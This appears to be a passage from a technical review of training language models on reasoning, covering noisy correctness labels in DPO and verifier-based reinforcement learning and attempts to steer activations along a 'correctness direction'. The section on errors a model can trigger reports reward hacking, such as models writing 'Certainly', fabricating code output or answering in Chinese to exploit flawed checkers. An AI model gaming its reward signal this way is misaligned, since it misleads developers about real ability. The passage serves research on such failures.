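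Among the judge's pairs that do contain a contrast, about 9% are reversed, so the best margin is about 2.3. This holds however often the model solves the problem, because $p$ cancels:

$$\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}=\frac{(1-f_+)(1-f_-)}{f_+\,f_-}.$$

For the rule checker the ratio is about 608 and the best margin is 6.4.

A margin limit of 2.3 restricts training little, because the weight on a correctly ordered pair has already fallen to about 0.1 by that point and training would have slowed down anyway. The pairs without a contrast probably do more harm. If their updates cancel, the first step on the judge's pairs at 20% accuracy points towards correctness only a third as strongly as it would with perfect labels. Reversals matter more when they are frequent, and at a reversal rate of 40% the best margin is only 0.4.

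The formula also assumes that the model can't distinguish reversed pairs from correct ones. Over several passes through the same data, a large model might memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones.

### Losses that correct for noise

If the rate of reversals is known, the loss can allow for it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same probability $\eta$ of being flipped, below one half. They compare two corrections. An existing one, conservative DPO, averages the loss for the label as given and the loss for the opposite label, with weights $1-\eta$ and $\eta$. This makes the model more cautious, but it doesn't recover the loss that clean labels would have given. Their own version subtracts instead:

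$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(m)-\eta\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\eta},\qquad \ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m}).$$

This loss exactly equals the clean loss when averaged over the random flips. The weight on each update becomes $\sigma(-m)+\eta/(1-2\eta)$, which is larger than in plain DPO. A reversed pair therefore does more harm than it would in plain DPO, but correctly ordered pairs gain the same extra weight and outnumber the reversed ones.

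Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, 40% of them with flipped labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 for plain DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for the new loss, which matched DPO on clean labels. In theory, when a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is flipped, the new loss needs about $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many pairs to offer the same guarantee, which is 1.5 times as many at 9% and 25 times at 40%.

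The extra weight never fades, which could be a drawback for reasoning. Lin and Han's experiments suggested that the fading weight in DPO protects a model's existing knowledge, and this correction partly removes the fading. A test on film reviews would not reveal any resulting loss of knowledge.

Plain DPO can also tolerate wrong labels fairly well without any correction. On a planning task, *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) measured the win rates of trained models against a larger model, PaLM 2-L. DPO's win rate was 83.0% with 10% of labels flipped and 79.6% with 30% flipped, compared with 47.7% before preference training. Conservative DPO again did worse, at 73.4% and 70.6%. However, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) finds that DPO tolerates poor-quality responses but is vulnerable to flipped pairs, and proposes reweighting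 the pairs.

These corrections treat each pair as either correctly ordered or reversed, but most of the judge's bad pairs have no correct order. *PLC-DPO* (2026) fits this problem better because it estimates the probability that each pair is clean, flipped or tied. It did better than the methods it was compared with at every flip rate from 5% to 30%, but the tests used chat data to which the experimenters had added flips and no ties.

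### Noisy labels in DPO for reasoning

Lin provides the closest test on reasoning, using models of 4 to 8 billion parameters that answer questions about images. Each model wrote four answers per question, a Gemini model scored them without seeing the reference answer, and DPO then trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. This raised one model's accuracy on new problems from MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with images, from 65.0% to 73.0%.

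The same recipe failed on MMMU, which covers 30 academic subjects. Across six combinations of model and judge, accuracy rose by 3.5 points on the questions used for training but fell by 1.4 points on 200 new ones. In one combination, only 52% of the chosen answers were correct. Keeping the pairs where the judge was most confident in the chosen answer raised this to as much as 87%. Keeping those with the largest gap in scores, which can simply mean that the rejected answer was terrible, lowered it to 47%.

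With the confidence filter, all six combinations did better on new questions than without it, and their average was 1.0 point above the untrained models. But training with perfect labels added only 0.8 points, so wrong labels explain the drop better than the lack of progress. These average changes amount to two or three questions out of 200, and all six combinations used the same test questions.

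Other projects have used labels that are bound to be wrong on some problems. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) uses no reference answers and labels traces as preferred if they reach the model's most consistent answer. This still improved accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, and adding some reference answers helped further. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) also labels traces by majority vote, and got its best results by starting with feedback from a stronger model. DPO can evidently work with imperfect labels, at least when the model's most common answer is often right.

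The usual measure of label accuracy can be misleading for DPO. Gupta and Joshi cite a reinforcement learning experiment in which the majority answer was right on 37% of problems at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were right. Most wrong answers didn't match the wrong majority, so they correctly received no reward. In DPO, every chosen trace for a problem with a wrong majority would be incorrect, however many of the other labels were right.

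### Random errors mostly slow learning

Researchers have studied noisy labels much more thoroughly in reinforcement learning with a checker. There, a correct trace has an expected reward of $1-f_-$ and an incorrect one has an expected reward of $f_+$. The difference is

$$J=1-f_+-f_-,$$

known as Youden's index. It is 0.85 for the rule checker above and 0.50 for the judge.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled how the probability of a wrong answer changes during training when labelling errors depend only on whether a trace is correct. If $J$ is positive, that probability shrinks towards zero, and noise affects only how fast. If $J$ is zero, the model drifts, and if $J$ is negative, the model gets worse until it is always wrong. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python, accuracy did switch from rising to falling as $J$ went from positive to negative.

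Training runs end long before the theoretical limit, so wrong labels that only slow learning can still lower the final accuracy. In the same experiments, Gupta and Joshi report 20.8% accuracy with clean labels. At $J=0.3$, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, so $J$ alone doesn't determine accuracy. They also cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed with only 30% flipped.

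The effect of wrong labels also depends on which labels flip together. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems, using the share of unit tests passed as the reward. The table gives the best score on 90 validation problems, measured by running the tests correctly.

| Labels used in training | Best score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.487 |
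| Correct labels | 0.900 |
| 10% of problems, all traces flipped together | 0.891 |
| 10% of individual traces flipped | 0.864 |
| A 30-billion-parameter judge | 0.871 |
| A 4-billion-parameter judge | 0.704 |

Flipping every label for a problem reverses its update, so on average the update keeps its direction but is multiplied by $1-2q$, where $q$ is the chance of a flip. Flipping labels individually can also create updates where there should be none. If all eight traces for a problem are correct, the model should learn nothing from them. But if each label has a 10% chance of being flipped, there is a 57% chance that at least one trace is labelled incorrect, and training then pushes the model away from that correct trace.

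Plesner and colleagues randomly chose which labels to flip each time a problem came up, so every problem had the right labels most of the time. But real checkers tend to repeat their mistakes.

### Labels that repeat the model's own mistakes

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested persistent errors by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own wrong answers as the reference answers, after removing any that turned out to be correct. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with clean data when 10% of the references were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all were wrong. Training entirely on wrong answers did no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box.

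The model learns this kind of error easily. It already tends to give these wrong answers, so it earned rewards more than twice as often on the wrong references as on clean ones. Zhu and Kang also tried several improved algorithms with half the references wrong, including one designed to correct for noise, and none did clearly better than the basic method. The noise correction assumes that errors are random, but these depend on the problem.

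Human mistakes in a real dataset had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang corrected their sample of text-to-SQL problems by hand and trained five models on each version. Accuracy was 5% to 12% lower with the original labels.

### Errors the model can learn to trigger

A false positive is exploitable if the model can produce whatever triggers it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to an otherwise perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. Each row of the table covers a separate training run for each model.

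| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
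| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Both models got around the formatting error by dropping the mark. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed Qwen, which learned to answer in Chinese. False positives were more harmful because once nearly every trace earned a reward, the models had little left to learn from and accuracy stopped rising.

"Certainly" and "python" had such different effects because of what the models wrote with them. "Certainly" came at the start of ordinary arithmetic. With "python", the models wrote code that they couldn't run and made up its output, so the checker was rewarding a bad method.

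The error rate before training predicted the result poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm than accepting them on both sides, even though it produced fewer errors at the start. A version of Qwen that never wrote "python" trained normally with the checker that rewarded the word. The original models also ignored the trigger when it worked only half the time.

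Ordinary judges have weaknesses of this kind. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as an answer. But models don't exploit every error. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward without affecting accuracy on new problems, and false positives did not increase over 800 steps.

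### What carries over to DPO

The results on random errors should carry over in part. At the first DPO update, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share reversed is

$$a-b=\frac{p(1-p)\,J}{v(1-v)},$$

where $v$ is the share of traces that the checker accepts. So DPO also starts in the right direction when $J$ is positive and in the wrong one when it is negative. But a fixed file contains the same wrong labels on every pass, so the mild losses that Plesner and colleagues found with fresh flips may be too optimistic for it. Wrong reference answers should carry over more directly, because they make the model's own mistakes the chosen traces.

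Reinforcement learning and DPO on fixed pairs should differ most when the checker's errors are exploitable. What follows is inference, because the experiments on such errors used reinforcement learning. With fixed pairs, the model writes every trace before training starts, so it can't search for the checker's weaknesses as it learns, but it can still learn a weakness that is already in the training data. Suppose a judge accepts every trace that begins with "Certainly" and otherwise makes no mistakes. If 2% of traces begin that way and the model solves half its attempts, about 4% of the chosen traces and none of the rejected ones will begin with "Certainly". DPO can exaggerate a small but consistent difference, as it did when training on a preference for three headings over two led to a response with 81.

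Repeated rounds bring the search back, though more slowly. If the first round raised the share of traces starting with "Certainly" to 20%, the word would open a third of the chosen traces in the next round. The process would stop only when the judge accepted every trace, leaving none rejected. *Mining or Synthesis?* offers some direct evidence. It reports that in repeated DPO on mathematics with 20% of the labels corrupted, sampling 16 traces per problem led the model to exploit the errors far more than sampling two and having the model correct its failures.

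Developers can also intervene between rounds. They can read a sample of the chosen traces before training on them, and look for words or formats that are common in the chosen traces but rare in the rejected ones. They could also label some rounds with a better checker. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on one step in ten, the models that had stalled mostly recovered, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step.

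## Is there a direction for correct reasoning, as there is for refusal?

Besides training on correctness labels, researchers have used them to look for a correctness direction, following earlier work on refusal.

### The refusal direction

Chat models refuse some requests, mostly ones their developers consider harmful. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) covers 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, the average activations on refused and answered requests differed along one direction, the refusal direction. Moving the activations along this direction changed how readily the model refused, and adding it made models refuse even harmless requests.

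That last result matters most because a difference between two sets of requests doesn't, on its own, show that the model uses that difference. The sets can differ on average in many ways, such as topic or tone. Changing the activation and seeing the behaviour change is much better evidence.

A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), finds that different kinds of refusal have different directions. Steering along any of them changes how often the model refuses by nearly the same amount, so the choice of direction mostly affects how it refuses. In reasoning models, refusal also depends on what the model has already written. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found that the chain of thought alone can sustain the model's decision. Mistakes presumably persist in the same way, since a wrong number in an early step stays in the text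 and later steps build on it.

### Subtracting one average from another

The usual way to find a direction is to take a difference in means. Let $D_+$ be a set of correct answers, $D_-$ a set of incorrect ones, and $a(i)$ the activation for answer $i$ at a chosen layer and token. The correctness direction is

$$v=\frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{i\in D_+}a(i)-\frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{i\in D_-}a(i).$$

To read correctness from a new activation $a$, one takes its dot product with $v$. A high value means that the activation resembles those of correct answers. To steer the model, one replaces $a$ with $a+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change.

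Another way is to train a linear classifier, often called a probe, to tell the two sets apart. Its weights also form a direction, but it may not be the same one. Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096, and six answers gave these values.

| Activation | Label | First number minus second | After adding (2, 0) | After adding (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | correct | 1 | | |
| (4, 3) | correct | 1 | | |
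| (6, 5) | correct | 1 | | |
| (0, 1) | incorrect | −1 | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (2, 3) | incorrect | −1 | (4, 3) | (3, 2) |
| (4, 5) | incorrect | −1 | (6, 5) | (5, 4) |

The correct activations average (4, 3) and the incorrect ones (2, 3), so the difference in means is (2, 0). This direction uses only the first number, and a cut-off of 3 gets four of the six labels right. Training a classifier would give the direction (1, −1), which gets all six right.

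The order reverses for steering, where (2, 0) works better than (1, −1). Adding (2, 0) moves each incorrect activation exactly onto a correct one. Adding (1, −1) is enough for the classifier to label the activations as correct, but it moves their average to (3, 2) instead of (4, 3). If the rest of the model used only the first number, adding (1, −1) would have half the effect of adding (2, 0).

Real models show a similar pattern. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two earlier studies of truthfulness, by Li and colleagues in 2023 and by Marks and Tegmark in 2024. Both found that steering along the difference in means worked better than steering along a trained classifier's direction.

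Both directions could also be useful for predicting correctness but have no effect when added to the activations. This would happen if the rest of the model didn't use the activations' components along them. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes the same point about a model's choices, where a variable can be easy to read from the activations without controlling what the model does.

### What can researchers read from the activations?

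Researchers usually measure reading with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct case scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Correctness is easy to read from a model's activations when answers are short and factual. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters right and wrong answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Classifiers distinguished the two with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. Once the activations were reduced to a few dimensions, comparing an activation with the averages for right and wrong answers worked about as well as a classifier. Pushing Qwen2-7B along the correctness direction shifted its rate of false answers by 9.1 points, so the direction has some causal effect on factual answers. But a direction learned on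 one dataset often failed on another, with AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66, until the researchers trained on several datasets together.

Long reasoning traces can differ in more ways between right and wrong answers. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compares correct and incorrect traces from Qwen3-8B on mathematics and science questions. Activations on correct traces showed less uncertainty throughout and a sharp move towards confidence near the end. They also aligned more with explicit reasoning and keeping track of intermediate results, while activations on incorrect traces aligned more with planning, slow thinking and admissions of not knowing. A difference in means would combine all of these differences. Some of them probably don't cause the mistakes, because hard problems lead to both doubt and mistakes. Pushing the model towards confidence may only make it sound surer.

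Programming gives a clear example of the difference between reading correctness from a model's activations and steering the model towards it. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters on short Python problems. They used a network called a sparse autoencoder to break activations into many separate features, instead of subtracting averages, and picked features that differed between right and wrong programs. One feature flagged wrong programs with an F1 score of 0.821, which they call reliable. That seems generous, since the feature's AUROC was only about 0.6 and the F1 score may be no better than that of flagging every program. The precision and recall reported for it and for a matching feature that flags correct programs imply that 59% to 71% of the programs were wrong. If 70% were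 wrong, flagging every program would also give an F1 score of 0.82.

When Tahimic and Cheng steered with their best feature for correcting programs, they fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the right ones. At those rates, steering every program fixes more than it breaks only if over 78% of them were already wrong. They suggest steering only when a mistake seems likely, which would need a better detector than the one they found.

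### COMPASS, a correctness direction that raises accuracy

Two studies from October 2026 reach opposite results on reasoning. In the first, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, steered three open models on mathematics problems. They worked with attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. Their method has four steps:

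1. Give the model each training problem once, with a prompt that asks for the answer directly, and record every head's activation at the last token of the prompt.
2. Label each answer correct or incorrect. For GSM8K, keep 800 of each.
3. For each head $h$, take the difference in means, scaled to length one, as the direction $\theta_h$, and measure the standard deviation $\sigma_h$ of the head's activations along it.
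4. Choose eight heads, and add $\alpha\,\sigma_h\theta_h$ to the output of each while the model answers new problems.

Choosing the heads turned out to be essential. When Dutta and colleagues instead chose the heads from which a classifier could read correctness best, as earlier work had done, Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 42.4% to 23.6%. So they chose heads by their effect on the first token of the answer. Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ list how often each token comes first in correct and incorrect answers. A head's score is

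$$s_h=(p_+-p_-)^{\top}\,W_U\,W_O^{h}\,\sigma_h\theta_h,$$

where the matrix $W_O^h$ carries the head's output into the layer's activation and $W_U$ turns an activation into raw scores for tokens. The formula estimates how far a push on that head would favour openings typical of correct answers.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that "To" opens 60% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, while "$" opens 20% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones. If a push on one head raises the raw score of "To" by 0.5 and lowers that of "$" by 0.3, the head scores $0.4\times0.5+(-0.4)\times(-0.3)=0.32$. "To" and "$" are the openings that separated correct from incorrect answers most in the example that Dutta and colleagues show. "To" typically begins a derivation, as in "To find the total", while "$" tends to begin a bare answer, where it marks either a price or mathematical notation.

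In one problem, Mary has 30 sheep, half of which give 1 kg of milk a day and half 2 kg. Asked for a direct answer, Llama wrote "15 kg". When steered, it began with "To find the total milk collected", worked out 15 kg and 30 kg for the two halves, and added them to get 45 kg.

The table compares the steered models with the same models prompted for a direct answer and for a chain of thought. SVAMP is a set of one-step arithmetic word problems.

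| Model and benchmark | Direct-answer prompt | Same prompt, steered | Chain-of-thought prompt | Average tokens, unsteered and steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.8% | 83.7% | 83.4% | 93, 143 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 76.2% | 89.8% | 92.3% | 68, 138 |
| Gemma 4 12B, GSM8K | 49.4% | 88.0% | 96.1% | 67, 140 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | 81.0% | 85.7% | 85.0% | 48, 81 |
| Gemma 4 12B, SVAMP | 74.7% | 79.3% | 94.3% | 3, 51 |
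| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 42.4% | 45.2% | 47.0% | 345, 515 |

Steering a single head raised Llama's GSM8K accuracy by 10 points, more than half of the full effect. Heads and directions fitted on GSM8K also transferred to a set of altered GSM8K problems, where they raised Llama's accuracy from 60.4% to 71.1%. On harder competition problems, directions fitted on MATH raised Qwen's accuracy from 35.4% to 49.1%, but Llama's only from 21.5% to 22.7%.

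Dutta and colleagues ran three controls on Llama. The unsteered scores differ slightly from those above.

| Control | Benchmark | Unsteered | Steered normally | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight random heads from the same layers | MATH-500 | 40.8% | 45.0% | 41.1% |
| The chosen heads, random direction | MATH-500 | 40.8% | 45.0% | 39.7% |
| The chosen heads, direction reversed | GSM8K | 65.0% | 82.9% | 46.8% |

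Reversing the direction is the most convincing of these, because the effect is large and changes sign as it should. The two random controls are weaker evidence because they use a benchmark on which steering gained only 4.2 points (21 of 500 problems), so they do little to explain the 17-point gain on GSM8K.

In the search that Dutta and colleagues show for Llama, steering worked best at the last layer alone, with a push of nearly 16 standard deviations. No attention layer comes after the last one, so a push there can affect the rest of the answer only through the next token. Much of the gain might therefore come from making the model write "To". A useful control, which is missing, would be to start each answer with "To" and leave the activations alone. A similar trick worked for Shao and colleagues, who made a model begin with a sentence about Python.

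### ChainSearch, where no direction helps

The second study, *ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026), started by training a model small enough to examine exhaustively, with four layers and 3 million parameters, on an arithmetic puzzle. The model gets six numbers and must reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. With the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, one solution is 10 × 50 − 75.

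The model writes out its search, giving an operation and the remaining numbers at each step. It writes "BACK" when it abandons an attempt and returns to an earlier state. Nwadike and colleagues first trained it on about 7 million traces of random but valid moves, then on about 800,000 traces that an algorithm produced using human players' strategies. No target appeared in both the training and test sets, so the model can't have memorised the test answers. It solved 71% of the test problems, leaving plenty of right and wrong traces to compare.

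They used two labels, one for whether the final answer is right and one for whether the target can still be reached after a step. In the example above, if the model multiplies 6 by 75, it gets 450, and no valid sequence of operations on the remaining numbers gives 425 without going back. If it multiplies 10 by 50 instead, it can still reach 425. A program can compute the second label exactly, so there is no need to estimate a step's value from sampled continuations.

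Linear classifiers could predict correctness from the activations. Final answers became easier to predict as the trace went on, which is unsurprising because more of the solution has been written by then.

Nwadike and colleagues then tried to steer the model with three kinds of vector: the classifier's weights, the difference in means, and a trained vector. To train the third, they kept the model fixed and adjusted the vector so that adding it made the right final answer as likely as possible. They compared answers with and without steering on the same 256 or 512 problems. The table gives some results for attention heads, including the most successful ones.

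| Vector | Wrong answers fixed, of 256 problems | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 5 | 4 |
| Directly adjusted | 5 | 3 |
| Classifier's weights, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

They tested 236 settings in all, varying the heads, layers, token positions and strengths, and none helped reliably. Randomly chosen heads did as well as those where the two averages were furthest apart. Reversing a direction didn't reliably reverse its effect, unlike in COMPASS. Steering before every step instead of once changed more answers, but mostly for the worse. The vectors did change how much the model wrote and how often it backtracked.

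With so few problems per setting, the tests could miss a small benefit. For the directly adjusted vector in the table, the net gain is 0.8 points with a random error of about 1.1, so a true gain of 2 points is possible, but one near 17 points is not. They may also have chosen a poor strength, because the sweep they show used only 16 problems per setting. The directly adjusted vector has a built-in disadvantage too, because they chose it to make the right answer likely after a trace the model had already written, and some of those traces had gone wrong long before the end.

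### Why do the results differ?

The models began from very different positions.

| | COMPASS | ChainSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Models | three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters | one model with 3 million parameters |
| Behaviour without steering | often answers with little or no working | always writes out its search |
| Activations compared | end of the prompt, before the answer | many positions within the trace |
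| How the heads were chosen | effect on the first token of the answer | distance between the two averages |
| Effect of steering | large gains where working was missing | no reliable gain |

COMPASS starts with a prompt that discourages the model from writing out its working, so steering restores an ability that the model has but isn't using. On Llama, the steered model never beat the chain-of-thought prompt by more than 0.7 points. Its gains were small on MATH-500, where the chain-of-thought prompt added only 4.6 points. The ChainSearch model already writes out its working on every problem, so there is no better mode for a vector to switch on.

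This also suggests that the COMPASS direction may represent whether the model is about to work through a problem or guess. Llama averaged 93 tokens per GSM8K problem when asked for a direct answer, far more than it takes to state a number, so it must have written out working fairly often despite the instruction. Answers with working are more likely to be right, so sorting answers by correctness would partly sort them by whether the model was about to work or guess. The difference in means could pick up that distinction without containing anything about valid reasoning.

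Gemma's results fit this account, though they cover only one model on two benchmarks. On SVAMP it wrote 3 tokens on average, so it almost never showed any working, which made a direction for showing working hard to find from the labels. Steering recovered less than a quarter of the gap to the chain-of-thought prompt on SVAMP, compared with more than four fifths on GSM8K.

COMPASS also contrasts activations from different problems. Each problem has one attempt and one label, and the activations come from before the answer begins, so part of the direction must reflect how easy a problem is for the model. Preference pairs avoid this because both traces in a pair answer the same problem.

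Another possible explanation is that 3 million parameters may be too few for a model to represent correctness in a usable form, but a third study is evidence against this. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) used Llama-3.1-8B, one of the COMPASS models, but on medical exam questions and with prompts that let it reason at length. It focused on questions the model answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts, and compared the failed attempts with correct ones on the same questions. A classifier could tell them apart with 81.5% accuracy.

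Liu still found no reliable gain from steering after trying 29 settings on 1,273 test questions. For one typical setting, accuracy changed by −0.2 points, with a plausible range of −2.8 to +2.4. Steering along the general direction from incorrect to correct lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. In the runs he examined, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers, so it was strong enough to affect the model. Taking a majority vote over ten attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, which shows that the model could have done better on these questions.

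Liu also added a refusal direction with the same code, and that did work. He proposes that the two directions differ in how entangled they are with the rest of the computation. He measures this by specificity, the share of a direction that does not overlap with the general difference between right and wrong answers. The refusal direction scored 0.999, and the direction for these reasoning failures scored between 0.12 and 0.21. This argument is weaker than it looks, because two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. A random direction would also score nearly 1, yet steering along random directions does nothing useful. The refusal score therefore shows that refusal has little to do with medical mistakes, but it doesn't show that high specificity makes a direction steerable.

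His results on entanglement are more persuasive. When he removed the direction for these failures from the activations, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made no difference on average. The model apparently needs whatever the direction encodes to answer correctly. A small network trained to adjust each activation individually, instead of adding the same vector to all of them, did raise accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 right ones wrong.

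A simpler reason to expect a fixed vector to fail is that the right correction depends on the mistake, whereas refusing is a single decision, and the same push towards it can work for any request. In the face-mask problem, the model has to write "12" instead of "14", but in another problem "14" may be right. No single vector can favour the right number in both unless it sets off a general process, such as checking the multiplication. COMPASS seems to have found a vector of this kind, which makes the model start a derivation.

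The best test would be to apply COMPASS to models that already have a chain-of-thought prompt. If accuracy rose above what the prompt achieves, the direction would contain something about how to reason well, not just whether to reason. The reverse test would be to train the ChainSearch model to give bare answers on some problems and full searches on others. If a correctness direction then raised its accuracy, that would confirm that the gain comes from switching between bare answers and full searches.

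### Steering how a model reasons

If vectors work best on general habits, it makes sense to look for those habits directly. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, using smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on traces from R1. GPT-4o labelled the sentences in 500 of the models' reasoning chains by function, such as expressing uncertainty, testing an example, or backtracking (dropping one approach for another). For each habit, the researchers then took the difference between the mean activations where it occurs and the mean over all the chains.

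Adding the backtracking vector made the models backtrack more on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The vectors for uncertainty and for testing examples worked the same way. Different habits mostly had different directions. Venhoff and colleagues measured only how often each habit appeared, so their results don't show whether changing that frequency improves answers.

Less reflection can help, at least when a model's output length is limited. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built on SEAL, an earlier method that finds paragraphs with words like "wait" or "verify", contrasts them with paragraphs of routine working, and steers the model away from the first kind. They suspected that many of those words don't mark real reflection, so they had the model continue ten times from just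 before each of 541 such paragraphs. The model reflected again in at least eight of the ten continuations at only 36 of these points. They built a new steering vector from those 36 points and removed the parts related to each problem's subject matter.

The table shows the results on MATH-500 for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Method | Accuracy | Average words | Reflection words per answer |
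|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 60.8% | 1,547 | 39.1 |
| Prompt asking for less reflection | 67.2% | 1,116 | 24.3 |
| SEAL | 73.4% | 1,103 | 10.3 |
| The new vector | 78.4% | 1,008 | 10.7 |

SEAL and the new vector suppress reflection about equally, so something else must explain the 5-point difference between them. The smaller number of examples isn't the whole explanation, because in a version of the test with shorter answers, vectors built from equally few randomly chosen points did no better than SEAL. The new vector also helped two other models with the same architecture, raising one's score from 66.2% to 81.6% and the other's from 72.6% to 81.2%.

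Much of the gain from steering probably comes from finishing within the token limit. Zhuang and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens and counted a trace as wrong if it hit the limit before giving an answer. When they cut the limit to 1,024 tokens, the unsteered model's accuracy dropped to 18.2%, and the benefit of steering grew from 17.6 points to 32.2. With no limit, the benefit might be much smaller. Training on An and colleagues' preference pairs, which favoured trimmed traces over long ones, also shortened answers and raised accuracy, so both methods may correct the same weakness in small reasoning models.

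Nwadike and colleagues point out that if changing a habit makes answers more accurate, then adjusting a vector directly for correct answers should change that habit without anyone naming it, but theirs didn't. However, their model learned from traces that an algorithm had generated to be purposeful, so it may have had no wasteful habit to change.

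## How does preference training compare with steering?

The steering experiments so far have compared a steered model with the same model without steering. Testing whether steering could replace preference training requires using the same pairs for both methods.

### Steering and DPO on the same hundred pairs

La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) compared preference training with steering in *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering*, using a steering method they call PaLRS. They ran each answer from 100 preference pairs in a public mathematics dataset through the model without its question. They took the difference between the model's mean activations on the chosen and rejected answers, rescaled this vector, and added it at one layer while the model solved new problems. They made a separate vector for coding from 100 pairs of programs.

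| Model | GSM8K, unsteered | GSM8K, mathematics vector | HumanEval, unsteered | HumanEval, coding vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34% | 41% | 38% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 70% | 60% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 82% | 78% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 45% | 53% | 15% | 23% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 75% | 77% | 52% | 60% |

The steered models did better on both benchmarks than models trained with DPO on the same pairs. On GSM8K, their scores were on average 10.4% higher in relative terms. For Llama 3.2 3B, making the steering vector took about 31 seconds, while DPO took 300.

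DPO barely changed the models. Calculating from the reported advantages gives GSM8K scores after DPO of about 44% for Mistral and 75% for OLMo, almost exactly the same as before training. La Cava and Tagarelli made three passes through 100 pairs, which is fewer than 40 updates at the listed batch size of 8, and used the same settings, including a small learning rate, for every model. Pang and colleagues used more than 55,000 pairs in each round.

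La Cava and Tagarelli tuned steering far more than DPO. For each model and task, they searched over the layer, token position, strength and even the random seed that picked the 100 pairs, then reported the best combination. They apparently chose it by its score on the benchmarks, using shortened versions with about 100 problems each. On 100 problems, the score of a model that is right 70% of the time has a standard error of about 4.6 points. If ten settings were equally good and their errors independent, the highest-scoring one would look about 7 points better than it is. The reported gains on GSM8K are 2 to 10 points, so selection could explain much of them. The experiment shows that a very short DPO run does little, but it doesn't show that steering beats a well-trained DPO model.

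One of the paper's examples of improved mathematics also reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning. A dentist drills 4 of a man's 30 teeth and caps 7 more than he drills, so he treats 4 + 11 = 15 teeth, or 50%. The steered model calculated 30 − 4 − 11 = 15, which is the number of untreated teeth, but called it the number treated. Its answer is correct only because the dentist treats exactly half the teeth.

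### Vectors found by training

Reinforcement learning can also find steering vectors. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one vector at each layer and trained only those vectors, rewarding traces that put the right answer in a box. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Vectors only | All parameters |
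|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3% | 23.2% | 22.7% |
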